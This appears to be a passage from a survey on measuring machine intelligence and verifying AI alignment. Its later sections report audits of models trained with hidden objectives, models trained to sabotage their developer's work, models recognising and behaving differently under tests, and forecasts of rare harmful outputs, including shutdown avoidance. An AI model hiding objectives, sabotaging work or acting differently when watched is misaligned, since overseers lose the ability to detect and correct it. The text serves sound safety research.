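where p(m) is the probability of task m and R(m) is the agent's expected score on it. This is Ray and Thakkar's reliability with scores in place of passes and failures.

The worst result can depend on a single task, which makes it as hard to find by sampling as the only input on which a function returns 1. It can also be misleading. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues discuss matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. One proposed scale ranks a player by the hardest class of opponents in which it beats every one. An excellent player that always loses to one very simple opponent would rank at the bottom.

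An average avoids this, but a single number can still fail to show how players compare. In one example, when the players are trying to match, player 1 always makes the same choice, player 2 copies its opponent's first choice from the second round on, and player 3 does the opposite of that first choice. When trying to differ, they reverse their choices. Over both roles, player 2 beats player 1 and player 1 beats player 3, but players 2 and 3 draw, so no scale can represent all three results.

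### The Legg–Hutter measure

An average also needs a distribution over tasks, and treating all possible tasks as equally likely doesn't work. If an agent has to predict the next bit of a series and every continuation is equally likely, it will be right half the time whatever it does. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this point. Hernández-Orallo replies that real problems do not come from random bits, and that some methods can be better than others on average if simple problems are more likely.

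Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses a distribution of this kind. For an agent π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(π, e).

The sum runs over all computable environments e whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, e) is the agent's expected total reward in e, and K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program for e on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. An environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 1/8, and one whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024.

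No procedure can compute this sum. One obstacle is computing K(e). A tester who finds a 50-bit program for e knows that K(e) is at most 50, but cannot in general rule out a shorter one. Another obstacle is listing the environments. A procedure that listed exactly the programs that always respond would confirm, for every such program, that it answers every input, and no procedure can do that. Even in a single environment, V adds up rewards over an endless future, and the environment may give no reward for the first billion steps. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter class their proposal as a definition rather than a test.

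The weights cause a different problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate that environments shorter than 8 bits have more than 99% of the weight. There are only 254 programs of one to seven bits, so an agent with a stored list of good moves for each could get nearly the highest possible score and still be helpless in all other environments.

The calculation is simplified because it counts one environment for each length, and the true share depends on the reference machine. Changing this machine changes K(e) by at most a constant, so people often describe the measure as absolute "up to a constant". But the constant is in the exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Someone could even choose a reference machine on which a favourite game has a one-bit program, which would give that game half of the total weight.

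### Two ways to get a number

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) propose a test for agents of any speed and any level of ability. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and get an estimate of the agent's ability, which improves the longer the test runs.

The test uses only environments that meet three conditions. An environment must react at once, so that the tester doesn't have to wait for late rewards. It must distinguish between agents, which rules out environments where the agent's actions make no difference. It must also be balanced in the score that agents can expect, so that environments with high rewards don't distort the total.

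They also replace K with a computable measure of complexity. The prototype used a variant of Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If a 20-bit program prints a text in 1,024 steps, the text's complexity is at most 20 + 10 = 30. To find out whether another program does better, the tester runs every other program only while its total stays below 30, which takes about 30 billion steps in all.

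The test starts with very simple environments, then adjusts their complexity and the speed of interaction to the agent's performance. This saves a lot of time. Suppose an agent copes only with environments of up to 12 bits. With the weights in the calculation above, only one random draw in 4,096 would be longer than that, whereas an adaptive test could reach such environments in a dozen steps. The final score reflects the complexity and speed the agent reached. But the simple error formulas for random samples do not apply to this score, because the environments are no longer independent draws from one distribution.

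In 2011, Shane Legg and Joel Veness instead kept the idea of the original weights and estimated the sum by sampling. They drew random programs in a tiny programming language and used each as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so there is no need to compute K. Limits on the number of interactions and the program's computing time ensure that every test ends.

Legg and Veness compared several artificial agents. The simplest learner only recorded the average reward from each action. Others used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every move. The most elaborate, MC-AIXI, built a model of its environment and planned ahead. As expected, MC-AIXI ranked highest, followed by the Q-learners and then the simplest learner.

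If results range from 0 to 1, a score based on a sample of 10,000 environments has the same 1.4-point margin of error as before. But with the simplified weights, only about 78 of these environments would have 8 bits or more, and the chance of drawing even one of 20 bits or more would be only about 2%. The score would therefore measure almost entirely how the agent does in very simple environments.

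### People against a simple program

In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a prototype of the anytime test to people and to a Q-learning program. Each agent moved between connected cells, where one object left rewards and another left penalties. The people and the program did the same exercises, and only the interface differed.

People did not clearly outperform Q-learning on the test. Hernández-Orallo concludes that the test is useful for comparing systems of the same type, but that its results do not reflect the actual differences between humans and Q-learning. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo offer several explanations. The prototype did not adapt to the agent, the patterns were simple, and there was no noise, which helped Q-learning. The environments also required no social behaviour. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think this last point matters most for people, whose intelligence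 developed among other intelligent agents. A randomly drawn environment almost never contains another intelligent agent.

As a remedy, they propose filling the environments with randomly drawn agents, testing these, keeping the better ones with high probability, and repeating. After many rounds, an agent would face capable rivals. They admit that a similar scheme for imitation games seems intractable, and suggest a chess-like rating system instead.

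The experiment raises the question of validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) divides validity into two conditions. A test is necessary if every intelligent system passes it, and sufficient if every system that passes it is intelligent. Human IQ tests fail the second condition for machines. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that nobody thought was intelligent, but it averaged 96 points on 12 IQ tests, about the same as an average person. It scored 108 on one test and 59 on another.

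A larger sample would have measured performance in the same environments more precisely, but it would not have made the prototype valid. The researchers recognised the problem because they already knew that people are more intelligent than a Q-learning table. This check is reasonable, but it reintroduces human judgement into a test that was meant to work without it. If testers keep changing the environments until people win, the theory no longer determines what the test measures. For an unknown agent, testers have no prior ranking to check the result against.

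### Universality and potential

Some abilities are undecidable in a precise sense, and universality is the clearest case. A machine is universal if it can run any program, given a suitable input such as the program's text. An interpreter, which reads a program and carries out its instructions, is universal if its memory is unlimited. Universality is a behavioural property, so Rice's theorem applies to it, but we can prove something stronger. Take any program p and write:

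```
t(n):
    run p on requests 0, 1, …, n
    run the interpreter on n
```

If p answers every request, t gives the same results as the interpreter and is universal. If p never answers request 50, for example, t answers no input from 50 on, so it is not universal. A procedure that could determine whether a machine is universal could therefore determine whether p answers every request. No procedure can do that for every p, even if it may change its answer any finite number of times.

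No physical machine is strictly universal, because its memory is finite. A tester can measure the share of programs, drawn from a stated distribution, that a machine runs correctly within a time limit. An interpreter that breaks down after a billion steps is not universal, but it would pass nearly every test of this kind. So would a machine that can run only the programs likely to be drawn.

Being able to run any program is also different from being able to learn. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out in *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests* that a universal machine needs an input that turns it into another machine, while an imitator has to work out the other machine's behaviour by watching it. In their imitation test, the tester draws a machine A with probability 2^(−K(A)) and sends the same questions to A and to the agent. The agent sees A's answer after each question,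 and its score depends on how often the two answers agree. An unprogrammed universal machine may fail this test completely.

Someone could program a machine to pass a behavioural test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose defining and measuring the abilities that a machine could acquire, in *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (2012) and *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (2013). We already judge animals, including people, by what they could become. A potential ability, in these papers, concerns how quickly a machine attains the ability and how likely it is to do so.

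*Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), another chapter of *The Measure of All Minds*, asks whether a universal machine could acquire any ability if properly educated, leaving speed aside. If education can include loading a program, the machine could acquire every ability that some program has. All universal machines would then have the same potential, so what a machine could possibly acquire would not be a useful measure.

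Probability does distinguish between them, but the probability depends on the distribution of environments, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe emphasise. Suppose the shortest program with a certain ability is 1,000 bits long and the machine runs whatever it receives. Random bits would give it this program with a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹, whereas a teacher who has the program could load it every time.

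To measure a machine's potential, a tester could train many fresh copies of it, each on a course drawn from some source, and count how many reach a given level. If none of 3,000 copies does, the source's courses probably succeed less than 0.1% of the time. A course from a different source might still succeed at the first attempt. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe distinguish permanent from temporary potential. For example, a universal machine can lose its potential if the first program it receives ignores all later inputs.

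### Compressing a system's outputs

*Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems* (Zenil, 2014) measures how strongly a system reacts to what happens around it. The test needs no task or reward, so it can also be applied to molecules or a robot arm.

The tester runs the system on inputs i₁, i₂, …, iₙ, records what it does, and compresses each record with an ordinary compression program. A repetitive record shrinks a lot and a random-looking one hardly at all. The tester adds the differences in compressed length between the records for successive inputs, and divides the sum by the running time and by n − 1. Repeating this for longer and longer runs gives a curve, and its slope is the system's score, which Zenil calls programmability.

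A rock behaves the same way whatever happens to it, so it scores very low. A factory robot that repeats one movement and ignores its surroundings also scores very low. Zenil reports high values for rule 110, a simple system of black and white cells that mathematicians have proved to be universal.

The score depends on the choice of compressor, inputs and running time, and it may not converge as the runs get longer. Zenil accepts this and compares the compressor to the judge in a Turing test, since both detect only some patterns. The score is meant to measure how easily people can program a system in practice, not what it could do in principle.

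Even so, the number can be too low or too high. The output of a machine that repeats its input for ever depends entirely on that input. But if the inputs are random strings of 100 digits, all the records compress to about the same length, so the differences are close to zero. If a machine instead prints zeros for even inputs and random-looking digits for odd ones, the compressed lengths differ more and more as the run continues, but nobody can program the machine to do anything else. Zenil recognises a similar problem with the weather, which varies greatly but is hardly controllable, and treats control as a separate dimension. A universal machine that waits for a 64-bit password will appear unprogrammable to any tester who does not enter it.

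### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block raised a more basic objection to behavioural tests in 1981. He described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block argued that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because the people who wrote the conversations did all the thinking.

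A machine can also pass any test of fixed length, including tests for agents, by using a table that lists the right action for every possible series of observations. If such a machine lacks intelligence, then intelligence is not a behavioural property, because it also depends on how a machine produces its behaviour. Two machines could then give identical answers throughout the test even though only one was intelligent.

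One reply is that the table would be too big. Suppose the judge can choose from 1,000 sensible messages at each turn. After 20 turns there are 10⁶⁰ possible series of messages, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A table with 10¹⁵ entries could cover every series of five messages, but from the sixth message on, the machine would usually need some other way to answer. Stuart Shieber used a similar argument in 2007 to claim that passing a long enough Turing test is good evidence of intelligence if we assume a limit on the machine's storage.

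The tester has to get this limit from outside the test, for instance from physics, because no test can show that a program is short. The judge must also choose the messages freely, since a table of 20 entries is enough to answer a script that the machine's makers have seen in advance. Under these conditions, the reply answers the practical worry that a real machine might pass this way. It does not refute Block, who only needed the table to be possible in principle, but that matters only if we want an account of what intelligence is rather than evidence about actual machines.

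Another reply is to add compression problems to the Turing test, as Dowe and Alan Hajek proposed in the late 1990s. According to Hernández-Orallo, passing would then be better evidence of intelligence, and the test could withstand objections such as John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. But if the compression problems are just more questions, a big enough table can contain their answers too. To exclude the table, we have to require that the machine's code be much shorter than a list of its answers. This requirement isn't about behaviour, and Dowe and Hajek did call one version of their proposal "non-behavioural".

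Being short is not enough either. Program A squares any number in a single line, and Sanghi and Dowe's short program did about as well as an average person on IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise warn against simply defining intelligence as the ability to compress. A short machine that passes a long and varied test on new questions must have some general method of answering them, but it could be searching through all possible replies for one that meets a simple criterion. A tester who couldn't see the code might notice only that the machine was very slow.

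## Trained AI models as objects of measurement

A language model is a program that continues a text, and nobody writes its rules by hand. Its developers choose a network, a fixed arrangement of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. A training procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers these operations use, until the network gives good answers. The weights are the model's code, because together with the arrangement they determine its response to every input. Developers can copy, search and change them. But a model can have 70 billion weights, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them, the way anyone can with `return 2 * n`.

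### A finite machine with too many inputs

A model receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It can process only a limited number of tokens at a time and computes with numbers of limited precision, so it is a finite machine. Its behavioural properties are decidable in principle, because a checker could try every input. With a list of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10¹⁹ inputs for the circuit with 64 input bits.

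Most models choose each token at random, using probabilities that the network computes. The same question can produce a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time, so a single run can't show how the model responds to an input. The machine is still finite, and each answer to a given input has a fixed probability.

A model with outside storage can carry out the steps of any Turing machine if it can read a symbol in a file, change it, move to the next position, and follow a small table of rules without mistakes. If the storage is unlimited, the arguments about AI agents based on Rice's theorem apply. Real storage is limited, but a few gigabytes of files have so many possible contents that the limit does not help a checker.

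### Agarwal's two barriers

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks whether any procedure could certify that a model is aligned, treating alignment as a property of the model's responses to all inputs. The procedure should be sound (it never certifies a misaligned model), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and fast (its running time is at most a fixed power of the model's size). Agarwal argues that a procedure can meet any two of these requirements, but not all three.

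The first barrier to checking a trained network is the amount of computation it can require. In a feed-forward network, the input passes through layers of units without looping back. A common kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such units can imitate logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and max(0, 1 − a) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A network can therefore compute whatever a circuit of about the same size computes. A fast procedure that could tell whether any given network ever outputs 1 on inputs of 0s and 1s would also solve Circuit-SAT, the same question about circuits, which would mean that P = NP. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking networks is also this hard when the inputs can be any numbers within given limits.

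Agarwal applies Rice's theorem to systems that can simulate every Turing machine and concludes that alignment is undecidable for them. Agarwal adds that deployed language models are not in this class because they have fixed input limits and finite precision, so the barrier for them is the hardness result. But Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that these are worst-case results. They do not show that any particular network is hard to check.

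Agarwal illustrates the second barrier, observation, with systems that receive a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 if x is above a threshold θ. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so tests on other inputs cannot distinguish them. Any n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a tester who must never certify a misaligned system has to reject some aligned ones.

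This example is weaker than it looks, because the tester knows that the boundary is 0.05, and a single test on the input 0.05 tells the two systems apart. The argument about gaps works only if someone moves the boundary after the tester has chosen the tests. Someone with the code could also read θ directly. In the proof, Agarwal counts the inputs that a procedure tries and ignores what it could learn from the weights, even though a procedure is defined as having access to the system. The second barrier is therefore a limit on testing from outside, like the one for functions that return 1 on a single input. Only the first barrier remains for someone who has the weights, but if P ≠ NP, it is enough to rule out a procedure that meets all three demands.

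Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1, then used a sound checker to try to prove that it always did. The checker computes the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, but ignores how the units depend on each other. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, such a method shows only that x − x is between −1 and 1. The checker certified parts covering up to 49% of the input region, but no larger ones. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

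Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second theorem predicts. But 32 units divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the output is a linear function on each piece. A computer could check every piece exactly in a moment, so the crude method limited the result. A large language model has far too many pieces to check this way.

### An audit with four kinds of access

Besides a model's code and behaviour, developers can use the texts they trained it on as evidence. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested what teams with different access could find out about the same model.

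AI models are often trained with a second network, the reward model, which scores their answers in place of human judges. For their experiment, Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described these errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five as well, and also exploited new errors that it had only read about in its input. Marks and colleagues concluded that it had a general objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. They also trained it not to admit this.

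Four teams who knew nothing about the training then had about three days to investigate. To succeed, a team had to explain an odd habit of the model, ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list more than 90% of the related behaviours. The table shows how long each team worked before it discovered the invented errors:

| Team | Access to the model | Training data | Hours until the discovery | Total hours of work by all members |
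|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, but one type of analysis forbidden | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Could only run it | No | Never (stopped after at least 14) | At least 70 |

The forbidden analysis used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often name. Team 1 used it to examine which features became active when the model processed a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours. One of these features concerned errors in reward models, and it led the team to the invented documents, which made up only about 450 of the 4.5 million training texts.

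Team 3 could have examined the weights but only ran the model. The team wrote the opening words of the model's answers, made to look like private notes, and collected hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and a nonexistent Oxford study. The team planned to search the training data for these terms, but shortly before doing so it found the relevant documents because an invented personal name happened to appear in one of them.

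Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues think the team could have succeeded in principle, because the model describes the errors in detail when asked about the Oxford study. But the team had to think of the right question among a huge number of possible ones.

Access to the training data separated success from failure. The table doesn't show that reading the code works better than running the machine, because Team 3 succeeded without reading the code and no team had the weights without the training data. In a later comparison, a simple search by meaning found the documents that had led Team 1 to the answer. The data also stated the errors outright, which may have made the task unrealistically easy for the three teams that had it. Marks and colleagues warn against using the hours to rank the methods, because the teams differed in size and experience.

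### Later audits

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can now repeat the experiment. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examines how well tools work without a search of the training data. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten possible behaviours at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if one of them was right.

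With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The most useful extra tool, which used another AI model to write many different text openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the network's internal activity did worse. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but sparse autoencoders had little effect on any group of models.

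These results show only what one agent achieved in limited time. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence it got from a tool, so a stronger investigator might get more from the same tools.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, repeated the blind game with five models. They had trained three to damage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and the other two were harmless. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher, given two hours to review the results, classified all five models correctly. The auditor's own summaries and average scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs.

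The evidence against the other two was in the records, often including an explicit statement of intent, and the auditor had usually flagged individual conversations correctly. Averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence, because even the harmless models behaved strangely quite often. A tester who wants to know whether a model *ever* does something therefore has to look at the worst cases one by one.

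### Two models that pass the same tests

Suppose that a model passes every test in one setting. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what this shows about its behaviour in another. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The test covers a finite set of possible interactions.
2. Models can respond to signs that they are being tested.
3. Some two models behave identically in all the interactions that the test covers and differently in others.

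No verdict based on the test can distinguish these two models, because both give each response with the same probability. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the model's responses, so each possible record has the same probability for both models.

The third assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, and the proof does not need the second. Moore's 1956 argument about a machine that counts its inputs already shows that a finite test cannot rule out every other machine, whether or not those machines can recognise a test.

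Whether a model can recognise tests affects estimates of its behaviour. If it can't, a tester can draw random samples of ordinary use, and two models that behave differently on a tenth of everyday inputs will soon produce different results. If a model can tell tests from ordinary use, the difference may never show up, however many tests the tester runs.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to reach a goal without falling into lava. In the original tests, guardrails always surrounded a bridge. A cautious agent failed in 0.009% of 100,000 runs, and an agent that takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails failed in 0.008%. Santos-Grueiro then removed the guardrails from half of the layouts. The cautious agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the shortcut-taking agent in 48.4%. A handful of tests without guardrails would have revealed the problem, unlike more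 of the original tests.

In a second demonstration, a small language model was trained on about 1,500 examples to give one label when its instructions stated that it was being evaluated and another when they stated that it was in use. It made no mistakes on new questions. But when the instructions were reworded with the same meaning, it gave the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases, including only one of the 1,440 meant to signal ordinary use. It had learned to react to particular sentences. The demonstration achieves its purpose of proving that such a model can exist. It is weak evidence of how often training produces one by accident, because these training examples were designed to teach the switch.

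The most useful part of the paper may be a bound that does not depend on the third assumption. Let V be the largest difference that a change from test to use can make to the probability of any kind of response. Let I be the amount of information that the model's input gives about whether it is in a test. Then

V ≤ √(2 · I),

where I is in natural units, in which a perfectly reliable sign carries about 0.69. If I is 0.005, no failure rate can differ by more than 10 percentage points between tests and use. To keep the difference below one in a million, I would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³. A tester could hardly show that so little information leaks, since any method for detecting signs of a test may overlook some that the model uses.

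The distinctions a tester can make also depend on what the tester observes. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) sorts everything an evaluator might observe into groups of things that look the same to it. The evaluator must give everything in a group the same verdict. For example, a grader who cannot tell a correct proof from one with a subtle gap will give both the same mark, and grading more proofs does not help. Adding another grader helps only if that grader can distinguish some pair that the first cannot. Two graders who notice different kinds of mistakes can therefore do better together than either alone. The same limit applies to measurements inside a network, because an instrument that gives the same reading for two internal states cannot show which one is present.

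### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model may mention this recognition in its output, or it may show only in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of it in 43% of the automated test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November 2026. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

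To produce these figures, an investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviewed each conversation, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The percentages are the shares of conversations that scored 6 or more, meaning that the model both appeared to treat the situation as a test and made a choice that was affected by this. The model may have recognised more tests than the percentages show, because they exclude cases where recognition didn't affect a choice. The percentages also depend on how reliable the investigator and the judge are. Applying the same procedure to conversations with real users would be a useful check, because every high score there would be a false alarm.

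cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how recognition changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that a sentence about being tested clearly changed the behaviour of Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but hardly affected its predecessor.

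Test results are a less reliable guide to ordinary use when a model behaves differently in tests it recognises. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails on those, but fails on 1% of other inputs. Its failure rate is then 0.1% in tests and 1% in ordinary use. The 3/N bound still holds, but only for the failure rate in tests.

If a model recognised tests at random, a tester could correct for it. For example, if the model recognised 43% of tests, whatever they were about, and never failed on those, the true failure rate would be the measured rate divided by 0.57, or about 1.75 times as high. But a test designed to provoke a rare failure, such as an invented emergency with an obvious temptation, is probably easier to recognise than a routine request. If the model recognises 99% of the tests that could make it fail, the true rate is 100 times the measured rate, and if it recognises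 all of them, no correction is possible.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Even if a model behaves the same in tests and in use, a test set of 1,000 queries may contain no failures while 100,000 real queries contain several. The 3/N bound would allow up to 300 failures in those 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures more precisely from the same number of test queries.

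A model's answers are random, so a query that produces a harmless answer may still have a one-in-a-million probability of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability, p. For a particular harmful text, a tester can compute p in a single pass from the network's output probabilities. A tester who could see only the answers would need millions of runs per query to estimate a probability that small.

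The forecast concerns the riskiest queries. Let q(n) be the value of p that only one query in n reaches. To find out how q(n) grows, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which is higher for riskier queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the share S of queries above ψ follows a simple rule:

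log S = aψ + b, with a below 0.

On a graph of log S against ψ, this is a straight line. They fit it to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Setting S to 1/n and converting the score back into a probability gives

−log q(n) = C · n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a).

Since a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows, so q(n) increases. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the exponent by 6/8. We would expect one query in 10,000 to have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴·⁵, and one in 100,000 to have a probability of at least about 10⁻³·⁴ (a 1 in 2,400 chance).

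Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was less accurate and underestimated the risk more often, 72% of the time compared with 34% for the new method.

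However, some of the errors were very large. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The line is fitted to only ten points, and a few unusual queries can change its slope.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for useful instructions. They predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether a model would avoid being switched off, where the forecast probability was off by 5 percentage points on average.

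None of these forecasts covered more than 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, while deployed models receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line can be extended further but could not check this. The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same source as those in the tests. It can only detect a risk that rises gradually from query to query. If a model behaves badly only after one secret phrase, the ten highest scores in the test set don't reveal it, just as failed attempts on the keypad lock don't reveal the code.

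### Better claims and better evidence

One response to these difficulties is to make narrower claims. Agarwal proposes that every safety claim should state which inputs it covers, what error it allows and what lies outside it. For example, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 0.1% of last month's coding requests, as judged by a named grader. Testing the model on three thousand of those requests, chosen at random, and finding no failures would support this claim. No theorem in this field rules it out. The claim would not cover next month's requests or failures that the grader misses.

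Developers can also take tests from real use. If a model only has to give a single reply, a recorded request is the best test, because it is exactly the text the model received from a real user and nothing in it can reveal the test. Treutlein and colleagues used recorded sessions, letting each model replace a single reply. They found that without data from the right setting, their sabotaging models would be hard to tell from the harmless ones, because the sabotage occurred mostly in Anthropic's own work. Replay is less convincing for an agent that acts over many steps. Once the agent does something that is not in the recording, the tester has to simulate what happens next, and the simulation may contain signs of a test. Users also change their requests over time, and attackers adapt to the model.

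*Measurement after release* avoids the need to imitate ordinary use. If a developer checks 30,000 randomly chosen replies each day, a day with no failures gives 95% confidence that the failure rate that day was below one in 10,000. However, any failure has already reached a user. Jones and colleagues suggest also recording the highest elicitation probability seen so far, because it can rise before the first harmful answer appears.

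Later evidence can also change a claim. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company cited its August 2026 risk report and said it had become less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Finally, testers can look *inside the model*. Two models that give the same answers in every test may still compute them differently, and Santos-Grueiro argues that measuring internal activity could then distinguish them. A difference alone would not be enough, because two harmless models can also compute the same answer in different ways. Changing the internal activity can provide stronger evidence. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested. If testers run the same tests with and without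 this intervention, the difference in failure rates estimates how much the model's recognition of being tested affects the results. The intervention might miss part of the representation or disturb something else in the network. To check for disturbance, testers could suppress an unrelated feature equally strongly and see whether the failure rate changes as much.
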